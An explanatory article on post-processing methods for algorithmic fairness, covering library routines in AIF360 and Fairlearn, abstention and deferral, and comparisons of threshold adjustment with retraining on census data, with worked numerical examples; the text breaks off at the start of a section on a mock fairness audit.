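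The German credit results show that the tolerance applies only to the sample used for fitting. When the routine adjusted for age, the gap was 3.3 points on the validation data but 10.4 on the test data, which contained only about 150 people. Adjusting for sex turned a negligible test gap into a 4.1-point gap in the other direction. The routine treats all gaps within the tolerance as equally acceptable, so it can widen a small gap if that raises balanced accuracy.

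### If no setting qualifies

When every setting falls outside the permitted range, AIF360's routine issues a warning and returns the setting with the most negative gap, although the user presumably wants the gap closest to zero. A negative gap means that the disadvantaged group does worse. If the available gaps were −0.30, −0.12 and 0.08, the routine would return the setting with −0.30, the worst of the three for the disadvantaged group.

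The default grid makes this unlikely because it includes thresholds near 0.99, which usually refuse almost everyone in both groups and so produce a gap near zero. Such a threshold meets the fairness limit, but its balanced accuracy is close to 50%. Users who narrow the range to exclude these thresholds are more likely to encounter the faulty fallback.

AIF360 also contains a second version of the method, designed to work with the machine learning library scikit-learn. This version centres the band at 0.5 and extends it by 0.1 on either side, whatever the data. By default it does not search for better settings or check the remaining gap. On a model with a gap of two points, it would still relabel everyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.6, and could easily create a larger gap in the opposite direction.

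The documentation shows how to add a search to this version. Its example excludes settings where the disadvantaged group's selection rate is more than ten percentage points below the other group's, but sets no limit on how far above it the rate can be.

### Coin flips at the moment of decision

Equalized odds post-processing chooses at random whose predictions to flip, as Lohia and colleagues pointed out. If the lender in the example with accuracies of 90% and 70% ran AIF360's routine twice with the same model and applicants, 37.5% of group A would get a different decision the second time.

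Fairlearn's routine would do much the same to some of the diabetes patients. Under the fitted rule, an Asian patient whose score is above both thresholds has a 78% chance of a positive prediction, and one whose score is below both has a 23% chance. Although the method equalizes error rates between groups, two runs would give different predictions for roughly a third of Asian patients, compared with about 7% of white patients.

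Both libraries let the user fix the random seed, so that the same batch of people always gets the same results. But IBM's routine uses the seed to choose which positions in the batch to flip, so adding one applicant or reordering the list can change whose decisions are flipped.

The routine also rounds the number of flips down to a whole number. At a flip rate of 25%, a bank that submitted a thousand approved applicants from group A in one batch would see 250 approvals reversed. If it submitted them one at a time, the routine would round 0.25 down to zero each time and reverse none. The fairness gap would remain, even though it had disappeared in the developer's tests on a large batch.

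Reject option classification is deterministic, so once an institution has fixed the model and the band, two people from the same group with the same score always get the same decision.

### Equally good models that disagree

Decisions can also depend on chance because training often involves random choices, such as which records each tree in a random forest uses. Two training runs can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* whether fairness methods make such disagreement more common.

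They trained ten versions of each model with different random seeds, then applied several fairness methods, including AIF360's equalized odds and reject option routines. One dataset covered 50,000 Brazilian students, and the models predicted whether each student's exam result was above the median. Among the adjusted models they selected for comparison, the average gap in error rates between racial groups fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

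For about half of the students, outputs varied less between versions with reject option classification than the original scores had, but for the other half they varied much more. In one experiment with a method that builds fairness into training, predictions for a fifth of students changed between versions almost at random. Long and colleagues also found more variation on Adult after adjustment.

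Part of the increase may come from the measurement, which compared the original models' scores with the yes-or-no outputs of reject option classification. If ten models give a student scores between 0.48 and 0.52, the scores hardly vary, but a threshold of 0.5 turns them into conflicting decisions even without a fairness adjustment. Comparing decisions before and after the adjustment would have separated the effect of the threshold from that of the fairness method. But another method in the study also produced yes-or-no outputs, and its versions agreed on 90% of the students, so the choice of fairness method seems to matter.

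A fairness constraint can create disagreement between models by ruling out the single best one. Long and colleagues give an example in which one threshold for everybody is the most accurate, but its gap in error rates is 0.15. If the permitted gap is 0.10, the best remaining choices are two thresholds, one on each side of the original. They are equally accurate and equally fair, so the objective doesn't favour either, but they classify people with scores between them differently. AIF360's reject option search may behave similarly, since several of its 5,000 settings can have almost the same balanced accuracy and a slightly different model can change which one it selects.

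Averaging several models reduces this kind of arbitrariness. For the method that builds fairness into training, Long and colleagues found that averages of 30 models on the Brazilian data varied no more than the original models did, and the gaps in error rates remained small. Averaging would not remove the coin flips in equalized odds post-processing, because those happen after the model predicts. An institution can calculate the chance of a coin flip in advance and tell applicants about it, but it can detect predictive multiplicity only by training the model more than once.

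### How developers use the libraries

Few public projects seem to have tested these routines on real decisions, though companies' private systems may differ. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 GitHub repositories that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. About 71% were for learning or exploration, and only 60 dealt with a practical problem such as credit approval or patient care. Post-processing made up 17.2% of the mitigation approaches found in those 60, compared with 44.8% for methods applied during training and 37.9% for changes to the data.

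One example is a credit scoring project that runs the reject option search from IBM's AIF360 on five kinds of model, each time with the default grid of centres and widths. The project also passes the name of an objective to the equalized odds routine, but the current AIF360 version of that routine does not accept this argument and would stop with an error.

Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments about the libraries and found that users often did not know how to apply the methods effectively or check the results. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, reviewed the online documentation of 20 methods in five toolkits and could not find out whether AIF360's reject option routine guarantees any level of fairness. They did find this information for Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, whose user guide also warns of significantly lower accuracy and levelling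 down. According to AIF360's reference page, the fitting step of its main reject option routine does nothing, but in the source code that step carries out the entire search.

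## Withholding uncertain predictions: image and text classifiers

The library routines for equalized odds and reject option classification give everyone a decision, even if it is chosen at random. Selective classification instead withholds the least certain predictions. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage (the share of cases decided) and usually raises selective accuracy (accuracy on those cases), but most of the gain may go to groups for which the model is already accurate.

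### Accuracy by group on five datasets

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on neural networks that were standard at the time. They chose five datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, most blond people are women, so a model that predicts hair colour can use sex as a clue. They formed one group from each combination of true label and misleading feature, such as blond men. The models never received the group labels.

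| Dataset | Task | Least accurate group | Its accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Blond men | Fell, from below 50% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird in photos | Waterbirds on land backgrounds | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Patients with fluid but no chest tube or other device | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
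| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Unrelated pairs with a negation word | Rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Even on MultiNLI, where withholding helped the least accurate group, the gap between that group and the next grew from 12 points to 20, because the next group's accuracy rose more, from 77% to 95%. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos in CelebA showed blond men, so their accuracy could fall without visibly changing the average. The X-ray result matters more in practice. Doctors treat fluid around the lung with chest tubes, so patients with fluid but no tube are the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

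To judge how evenly the benefit was spread, Jones and colleagues compared the real classifiers with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions at each threshold but distributes them across groups at random. The least accurate groups did substantially worse under the real classifiers.

### Confident errors

Each group's distribution of signed confidence explains this. Signed confidence is positive when a prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. For a binary classifier that gives its predicted class a probability p, confidence is ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and 1 when p is about 88%. A threshold of 1 removes every case with a signed confidence between −1 and 1, leaving only the two tails of the distribution.

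Suppose a model classifies 900 cases from a large group and 100 from a small one, then withholds the predictions it is unsure of.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 630 | 15 |
| Right but unsure | 180 | 45 |
| Wrong and unsure | 80 | 15 |
| Wrong but confident | 10 | 25 |
| Accuracy at full coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Coverage after withholding | 71% | 40% |
| Selective accuracy | 98% | 38% |

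Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 95%, but accuracy in the small group falls from 60% to 38% because withholding removes three quarters of that group's correct predictions and only three eighths of its wrong ones.

A fall in selective accuracy does not necessarily mean more wrong decisions overall. If a human reviewer gets 90% of the withheld cases right, the small group's final accuracy rises to 69%. But even a perfect reviewer could not raise it above 75%, because nobody reviews the 25 confident errors. Jones and colleagues studied only selective accuracy and left the downsides of abstention to later work.

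In an ordinary demographic group, accuracy can fall like this only if the scores are badly calibrated for that group, since confident predictions would otherwise be right more often. In the study, however, everyone in a group has the same true label, so accuracy among blond men is a true positive rate, which can fall even when the scores are calibrated for men. If 10 men score 0.9, 30 score 0.6 and 200 score 0.1, the model identifies 27 of the 47 blond men, or 57%. If it withholds predictions for the men who score 0.6, it identifies 9 of the remaining 29 blond men, or 31%.

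Jones and colleagues proved that for many symmetric distributions of signed confidence, including the normal distribution, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if accuracy at full coverage is above 50%, and never increases it if accuracy at full coverage is below 50%. The table below applies this result to three groups with normally distributed signed confidence and a standard deviation of 1.

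| Mean signed confidence | Accuracy at full coverage | Coverage at a threshold of 1 | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The gap between the first two groups grows from 24 points to 27, although both improve. If those groups were the same size and the same right and wrong predictions were distributed between them at random, the second would reach 77% instead of 68%. Jones and colleagues proved that the less accurate group never does better than this random benchmark when the two distributions differ only in position and their shape is of a common kind that includes the normal. The X-ray data nearly met these conditions.

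### Equal accuracy before withholding

To reduce the gap in accuracy before withholding any predictions, the researchers retrained the models with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The retrained models had much more similar accuracy across groups at full coverage. As coverage fell, accuracy in the least accurate group now rose consistently, at about the rate of the random benchmark, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

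In theory, equal accuracy at full coverage is not enough, because the result depends on the whole distribution of signed confidence. In these experiments, the retraining also made the distributions more alike. Accuracy still fell in two MultiNLI groups at about 20% coverage, but wrong labels explain much of the drop. Of the 20 most confident examples the researchers inspected in those groups, 17 were mislabeled. The method needs group labels for the training data but not when the model is in use, and an institution that cannot retrain its model cannot apply it.

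Newer image models still have uneven coverage across groups. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied CLIP and SigLIP, which link images with text, without retraining them. They showed that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. Confidence can be measured in several ways, such as by the highest class score or its lead over the second-highest, and the effect of this choice on the coverage gap varied between datasets. They also compared each improvement with the effect of adding random noise to the scores, which can make coverage more even but makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

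Withholding uncertain cases does little by itself to make decisions more equal. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) reports that, on US census income data, methods allowed to abstain had the lowest error, but methods that decided every case did best on five of six fairness measures.

### Fixed coverage with demographic parity

The post-processing method in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) fixes each group's coverage, the share of its cases that get a decision, and requires equal selection rates among those cases. Suppose the lender must decide 80 cases out of 100 in each group and approve half of those 80. It makes the fewest expected errors by approving the 40 applicants with the highest scores, refusing the 40 with the lowest and withholding a decision on the 20 in between. Each group therefore has two thresholds, which follow from its own ranking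 of scores.

The lender then only has to choose the common selection rate that gives the lowest expected error. Schreuder and Chzhen find the rule with a linear program. This step needs applicants' scores and groups but not their true outcomes, so the lender can fit it to recent applicants whose loan outcomes are not yet known. The original model still needs labelled data for training, and the thresholds will be poor if its scores are.

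The trade-off is visible if the lender's group B is compared with a new group C, again using calibrated scores.

| Score | People in group B | People in group C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 20 |

| Share withheld in each group | Selective accuracy without a fairness rule | Selective accuracy with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 73.5% |
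| 20% | 86% | 77.5% |
| 40% | 90% | 82% |

Schreuder and Chzhen present abstention as a way to avoid the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, though some cases then get no prediction. In the example, parity still lowers accuracy by seven to nine points at equal coverage. Withholding 40% of cases brings accuracy under parity back above the original 81%, but withholding the same share without a fairness rule would raise it to 90%.

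Parity also changes which cases people review. With 20% of decisions withheld and half of the decisions positive, the lender approves everyone in group B with a score of 0.4 and withholds decisions on 20 people with a score of 0.1. In group C, it withholds decisions on ten people with a score of 0.9. Human reviewers therefore receive many cases for which the model's prediction was fairly certain.

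*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) extends this kind of post-processing to more than two classes and to combinations of constraints, such as equalized odds with a limit on abstention. An institution can also use the method to set a maximum error rate and withhold as few predictions as possible.

### Abstaining without harming a group

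Neither a fixed coverage rate nor parity ensures that every group's accuracy stays at least as high as before. Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, add that requirement. Their method has two stages. First, an integer program, an optimization problem with whole-number choices, decides for each training case whether to withhold the prediction and, if not, whether to flip it. It minimises errors among the decided cases under three limits:

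- the fairness gap must stay within a chosen tolerance;
- the share of cases withheld in each group must stay below a maximum;
- the error rate among each group's decided cases must not exceed that group's original error rate.

Flipping is necessary because withholding alone may not close a large gap. If a model approves 30% of one group and 70% of another, withholding 10% of the second group's cases can lower its approval rate only to 60%. Flipping another 20% of that group's cases from approval to refusal lowers it to 40%, within ten points of the first group's rate.

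The integer program uses the true outcomes, which are unknown for new applicants, so the second stage trains two small neural networks to predict its choices, one for withholding and one for flipping. To make these choices easier to learn, the researchers first reassign them among cases with the same group, true outcome and original prediction. They withhold the least confident predictions, flip the next least confident and keep the rest.

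Yin and colleagues count withheld cases as not approved when they compare selection rates, because excluding those cases can raise a group's approval rate without anyone else being approved. For example, if a model approves 30% of a group and withholds a decision on another 10% that it would have refused, the approval rate among decided cases rises to 33%. But their rule lets a bank narrow a gap by leaving qualified applicants without a decision. Under their theorem on demographic parity, if base rates differ by 30 points, the model errs on 10% of each group and the permitted gap is five points, the bank must withhold at least 5.6% of the cases in the group with the higher base rate. If the permitted gap is ten points, it need not withhold any.

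The integer program always has a solution for equal opportunity and equalized odds because it uses the true outcomes and can satisfy every limit by flipping all the wrong predictions. The networks don't have access to the outcomes, so little can be inferred from this guarantee about new applicants. On COMPAS, the flipping network matched the program's choices in only 76% to 89% of training cases, depending on the criterion and the abstention limit.

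*Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* tests the method on Adult, COMPAS and law school records, with abstention limits of up to 30%. On the Adult test data, the original model was 89% accurate and had a 20-point gap in true positive rates between men and women. Depending on the settings, the method reduced the gap by roughly 4 to 18 points. Accuracy among decided cases rose by less than one point in one group and by up to two points in the other. Across the datasets, the paper reports better combinations of fairness and accuracy than two earlier abstention methods, with a slight loss of accuracy in a few cases. The main drawback was that the method left some cases undecided. Requiring similar abstention rates across groups would leave the program fewer options, so the error rate could only stay the same or rise.

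### What deferral makes possible

Withholding some predictions can satisfy fairness criteria that conflict when everyone gets a decision. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) studies deferral, which passes some cases to another decision-maker. With calibrated scores, an institution can equalize both positive and negative predictive values across groups if it sets two thresholds per group and defers the cases between them, which is not possible in general with a single threshold per group.

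A more flexible rule also equalizes true and false positive rates among the decided cases. It defers people at random, with probabilities that depend on their score and group, so that the remaining cases have the same distribution of scores in every group. Because deferral is random among people with the same score and group, the scores stay calibrated, and the remaining cases also have equal base rates across groups. Any rule that then classifies these cases by score, ignoring group membership, will have equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups.

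The lender can keep 10 people with a score of 0.9, 15 with 0.6, 10 with 0.4 and 20 with 0.1 from each of groups B and C. At a threshold of 0.5, both groups then have a true positive rate of 75%, a false positive rate of 23% and a positive predictive value of 72%. But the lender has deferred 45% of each group, and accuracy on the rest is 76%, down from 81%. Almost all the deferred cases were easy to classify: 40 people in group C with a score of 0.9 and 40 in group B with a score of 0.1.

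If a human reviewer applies the same threshold to those cases, everyone deferred from group C gets a loan and everyone deferred from group B is refused. Each applicant then gets the decision the original model would have made, and the original disparities return. As Canetti and colleagues point out, the impossibility results still apply to the whole process, including the reviewer.

They tested both kinds of rule on COMPAS scores for 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants.

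| Measures equalized among decided cases | Defendants deferred | Share of all cases deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative predictive values | Those between two thresholds | Under 20% |
| Both predictive values and both error rates | Only white defendants | About 25% |
| Both predictive values and both error rates | Only black defendants | About 36% |
| Both predictive values and both error rates | An equal share of each group | About 25% |

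The two-threshold rule deferred the fewest people but was much stricter towards black defendants. The other rules mostly deferred defendants with very high or very low scores, as in the example. Deferring only white defendants affected fewer people in total because that group was smaller, but it meant deferring about two thirds of them.

### Who bears the cost

Deferral can keep a defendant in jail until another hearing, or require a patient to have an invasive test. A delayed loan may harm a poor applicant more than a rich one, even if both are eventually approved. The institution must also pay for the reviews, though it may be able to use money saved by automating the other cases. Whether deferral is worth the harm and expense depends on how accurate and fair the next decision is. Canetti and colleagues contrast a more accurate medical test with a judge, who may be biased as well as mistaken.

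These drawbacks are likely to affect small groups when the rule is based on uncertainty. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. The method by Lenders and colleagues gives reviewers more information. When it rejects a prediction as unfair, it shows the rule that the prediction triggered and how the model treated similar people, so the reviewer can see what to correct.

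*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects to using confidence at all, because low confidence may only mean that data are scarce. Its method abstains when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a subgroup as unfair. A small subgroup rarely provides that much evidence, so the method does not abstain merely because a subgroup is small.

### Language models that decline to answer

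Language models can also decline questions when their confidence is too low, and a shared confidence threshold again favours some users. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, cites work by Yao and colleagues in which one threshold accepted English requests more often than requests in other languages. English requests were still answered most often when each language had its own threshold, set so that all languages had the same error rate among answered requests.

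A limit on each group's error rate has a similar effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method designed to keep every group's error rate within a fixed limit, which was 10% in the experiments. It warns that a group with a persistently high error rate will get fewer answers, and advises developers to monitor the share of questions answered in each group.

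In the example with normally distributed confidence, suppose the classifier must keep its error rate within 10% for each group. It could answer 81% of questions for the group with 84% accuracy at full coverage, but fewer than one in 10,000 for the group with 60% accuracy.

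## Comparing thresholding with retraining on census data

When two researchers trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, no retrained model clearly beat group thresholds applied to the most accurate scores. Many researchers have assumed that post-processing loses more accuracy than necessary, because it corrects a model that was trained without regard to fairness, and in theory retraining can do far better.

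### A correction that ends in guessing

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which correcting a finished classifier fails completely. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay, and knows each applicant's group and savings record. Group membership matches the outcome for 90% of applicants. The savings record matches it for 80% and is equally informative in both groups.

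| Group | Savings record | People | Would repay | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 370 | 360 | 97% |
| A | Poor | 130 | 90 | 69% |
| B | Good | 130 | 40 | 31% |
| B | Poor | 370 | 10 | 3% |

The most accurate classifier ignores savings. It approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B, which is correct for 900 people. Post-processing these labels cannot distinguish between members of the same group, so the true positive rate must equal the false positive rate within each group. Under equalized odds, accuracy falls to 50%.

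A lender that approved everyone with a good savings record would make the correct decision for 800 people. Its true positive rate would be 80% and its false positive rate 20% in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds.

The example does not contradict Hardt and colleagues' optimality theorem, which assumes that post-processing starts from the ideal score, shown in the last column of the table. Thresholds of 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B approve exactly the applicants with good savings records, so post-processing the scores would have reached 80% accuracy. The lender lost the other 30 percentage points of accuracy by converting the scores to labels before post-processing.

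Scores do not help if the model is too restricted. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues allowed the model to use only one feature. The best single feature is group membership, so everyone in group A gets a score of 0.9 and everyone in group B gets 0.1. Post-processing again reduces the predictions to guessing, although a model that used only the savings record would have been fair and 80% accurate. The assumption that the score is close to the ideal one does not hold in this example.

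They concluded that training should take fairness into account, but kept post-processing as a second step. Their procedure trains a classifier under an approximate constraint on half the data, then corrects its labels on the other half. A complex model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new cases. The correction fits only four probabilities, so it is less prone to this problem.

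Later theory is more favourable to post-processing. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, showed that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds is a modified version of the best unconstrained classifier. For demographic parity, their rule scores each prediction by how much flipping it would narrow the fairness gap relative to the expected loss of accuracy, then flips those with the highest scores. For equalized odds, each person has two such scores, one for each error rate, and the rule flips a prediction when a weighted sum of them is high enough. The method can use an estimate of someone's group when the lender does not know it. But the proof assumes the true probabilities are known, so the method's practical value also depends on how closely a trained model estimates them.

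### Five census tasks

Folktables, a Python package, turns responses to the American Community Survey (ACS) into prediction tasks. Its income task is a larger and more recent version of the Adult dataset. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) used five of these tasks, with data from 2018.

| Task | What the model predicts | People | Training behind the most accurate scores |
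|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | Ordinary |
| ACSTravelTime | Commuting time | 1.4 million | Fairness pre-processing |
| ACSEmployment | Employment status | 2.3 million | Fairness pre-processing |
| ACSMobility | Change of address | 0.6 million | Fairness constraint in training |

The researchers trained 1,000 models for each task. They used four ordinary types of model, including logistic regression and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. They also combined these with five fairness methods that change the data or the training. This gave 20 combinations, each trained with 50 random settings.

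The main experiment compared error rates across four racial groups. Further experiments repeated all five tasks with only the two largest groups, white and black, and added a survey of medical care with 49,075 people. In total, the experiments covered 11 scenarios and 11,000 trained models.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt identified two errors in earlier comparisons. First, they compared methods that left different gaps between groups' error rates. Post-processing usually made the error rates exactly equal, while most retraining methods left a gap, which made it easier to preserve accuracy. Second, the methods started from different models, so a retrained model could be more accurate because it had better scores, even if its way of enforcing fairness was no better.

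The following invented results show how both errors can mislead. The gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| Classifier | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.20 | 80% |
| Ordinary model, post-processed to exact equality | 0 | 74% |
| Model trained for fairness | 0.05 | 76% |
| Model trained for fairness, unprocessed | 0.19 | 79% |
| Ordinary model, post-processed to a gap of 0.05 | 0.05 | 77% |

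The last row shows that the ordinary model is more accurate than the fairness-trained one when both have the same permitted gap. The first three rows alone could suggest instead that retraining saves two points of accuracy. The fourth row comes from unprocessing, which keeps the fairness-trained model's scores but drops the constraint and gives each group the threshold that maximises accuracy. It shows that those scores are slightly worse than the ordinary model's.

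Cruz and Hardt applied this idea to each dataset in five steps:

1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess every model on a validation sample, including the ordinary ones.
3. Select the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
4. Post-process that model's scores for each permitted gap, from zero up to the gap it has without a constraint, in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

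The fourth step traces a fairness–accuracy frontier, the highest accuracy available at each permitted gap. On every dataset, this single model's frontier matched or beat all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals.

On ACSIncome, the ordinary and fairness-trained models at first had quite different accuracies and gaps, but after unprocessing, the two sets of results overlapped. This showed that the fairness methods had mostly moved the models to different operating points, which adjusting thresholds can do after training. One of the two best retraining methods also took about ten times as long to fit as ordinary gradient boosting, whereas finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available.

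Retraining can still be useful. In three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. An institution that considered only ordinary models would have adjusted thresholds on less accurate scores in those tasks, though the difference may have been very small. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may predict better simply because they use more computing power.

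Some of the 11 scenarios were also easy. With two racial groups, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.01 on both ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, so there was almost nothing to correct. Cruz and Hardt advise against using those two versions to compare fairness methods. ACSIncome was a harder test, with a gap of 0.16 for two groups and 0.38 for four. The medical survey had wide confidence intervals, so a match there is weaker evidence than a match on a million census records.

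The researchers found no real case like those Woodworth and colleagues described, probably because gradient boosting produces nearly ideal scores on large tables of data. They did not test images or text, and they expected scores to be further from ideal on small datasets. A hospital with a few hundred records, or a lender restricted to a short scorecard, can't assume that the result applies. An institution barred from using group membership in its decisions can't assume this either, because it could not apply separate thresholds to each group.

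### Allowing a small gap

Exact equality requires every group to be at the same operating point. With a tolerance r, groups may have different points, as long as neither error rate differs by more than r between any two groups. Cruz and Hardt find the most accurate set of points with a linear program. In one of their examples, exact equality required random decisions, but a tolerance of 0.05 made them unnecessary.

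Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.90 in group A, and rates of 0.18 and 0.82 in group B. The groups are the same size, and half of each would repay. If the lender has only the predicted labels, it must worsen group A's rates to match group B's in order to equalize them exactly.

| Permitted gap | Group A's error rates (FPR, TPR) | Accuracy in group A | Overall accuracy |
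|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.18, 0.82) | 82% | 82% |
| 0.02 | (0.16, 0.84) | 84% | 83% |
| 0.05 | (0.13, 0.87) | 87% | 84.5% |
| 0.08 | (0.10, 0.90) | 90% | 86% |

A tolerance of 0.05 recovers 2.5 of the four percentage points of accuracy that exact equality would lose. The same tolerance also recovered 2.5 points in the earlier example with accuracies of 90% and 70%, but there exact equality would have lost ten.

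Each additional flip in this example loses the same amount of accuracy. When the lender moves thresholds instead, later changes lose more than earlier ones, so tolerating a small gap avoids the changes that lose the most. In the reject option example with evenly spread scores, closing a 20-point gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by one point. Closing only 15 points of the gap would lower it by 0.56 points, so leaving a quarter of the gap open avoids 44% of the loss.

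Woodworth and colleagues proved a limit on how much accuracy can be recovered by allowing a gap in error rates instead of requiring exact equality. If a classifier is better than chance and its error rates differ between two groups by at most r, randomly flipping some of its predictions can give both groups the higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two true positive rates. No rate worsens by more than r, so accuracy falls by at most r. Allowing a gap of five percentage points can therefore recover at most five points of accuracy, however much is lost under exact equality.

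Some tolerance is unavoidable because a sample cannot establish that two groups have exactly equal error rates. If the sample contains two repayers from one group and three from the other, the first group's true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a perfectly fair rule would usually show a gap. In Woodworth and colleagues' test for unfairness, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many cases. The rarest combination of group and outcome determines how large the sample must be.

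### Training on private synthetic data

Organizations that cannot share personal records sometimes release synthetic data, artificial records generated to resemble the real ones. Differential privacy limits what such data can reveal by adding random noise, so that changing one person's record cannot change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. Smaller values of ε, called the privacy budget, give stronger protection. The noise can make a model's predictions worse for some groups than for others.

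Angelozzi and Arcolezi's *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested whether fairness methods still work on models trained on such data. It used four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, the Utah part of ACSIncome and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. It tested eight methods from AIF360 with three kinds of classifier and 12 privacy budgets, repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. The budgets ranged from 0.05, which allows probabilities to change by about 5%, to 20, which allows them to change by a factor of 485 million and so guarantees almost no privacy.

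The models were trained on synthetic records and tested on real data. The table compares each model with a fairness method to the same model without one, across 20,998 pairs.

| Gap between groups | Average change in the gap | Pairs in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rates | −11.9 points | 72.6% |
| Selection rates | −8.8 points | 74.4% |
| Accuracy | +2.0 points | 40.0% |

Reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing gave the most reliable trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Reweighing, which gives some training records more weight, was also reliable but usually lost some accuracy. The two methods that act during training kept accuracy close to that of the unadjusted models but narrowed the gaps between groups less, and tuning their settings did not change this.

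Calibrated equalized odds had the most variable results. In some settings it kept accuracy high but hardly changed the gaps in true positive and selection rates, which is unsurprising because it equalizes only one error cost.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi think post-processing did well because it corrects predictions directly, while the other methods have to learn their corrections from noisy records. They also fitted it on real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover, which gave it an advantage. When they fitted it on private synthetic records instead, the two leading methods still performed best, although the noise had more effect at privacy budgets below 1.

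To compare the stages, they combined accuracy (or F1, another measure of predictive performance) and the fairness gap into one score:

distance from ideal = √(½ × (1 − accuracy)² + ½ × gap²)

The study compared the best result from each stage in each setting. The better of the two post-processing methods, reject option classification and equalized odds, beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of comparisons and the best method used during training in 79.2%.

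This ranking depends on how the score weighs accuracy against fairness. A model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 20 points has a distance of 0.20. Closing the gap completely would improve the score as long as accuracy stayed above about 72%. An institution unwilling to give up eight points of accuracy to close the gap might rank the methods differently.

The benchmark also compares methods that leave different gaps, which is one of the errors Cruz and Hardt identified. A single score does not show which method is most accurate at a given gap. The researchers did not fully measure equalized odds, because none of their three measures isolates false positive rates.

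Accuracy losses could still be large. On the artificial dataset, reject option classification brought gaps close to zero but lowered accuracy or F1 by between a few and just over ten percentage points. Equalized odds post-processing typically lost more for a similar reduction in the gap. With a different generator of synthetic data, models performed well below those trained on real data even at weak privacy settings, and no fairness method made up the difference.

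### The cost of the constraint

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcomes as correct. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital that selects patients for a treatment using past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. If minority patients have had less access to care, their costs understate their need. Equalizing error rates against costs could still leave the selected minority patients sicker than the other selected patients. Both a retrained model and a post-processed one would have this fault, and testing them against the same records would not reveal it.

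Akpinar and colleagues built a tool that adds a known bias to training data and tests the resulting models on unbiased labels. In their simulations, training under equalized odds could correct for missing members of a group, but only with considerable data. On smaller datasets with little or moderate bias, it did no better than ordinary training.

Even with correct labels, the best way to meet a fairness constraint can lower accuracy substantially. Cruz and Hardt compared methods at the same permitted gap, so their result helps in choosing a method but doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by meeting the constraint. In the earlier example with accuracies of 90% and 70%, retraining could reduce the ten-point loss only by improving predictions for group B. In another experiment on census tasks, post-processing lowered accuracy by 13.3 points.

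## A thirteen-point accuracy loss on US census tasks

The 13.3-point loss comes from *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025), which reports a mock fairness audit of the kind an agency might commission before choosing a model. The audit compares several ways of training or adjusting a model, measures their accuracy and the gaps between groups, and recommends one.

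### How the audit worked

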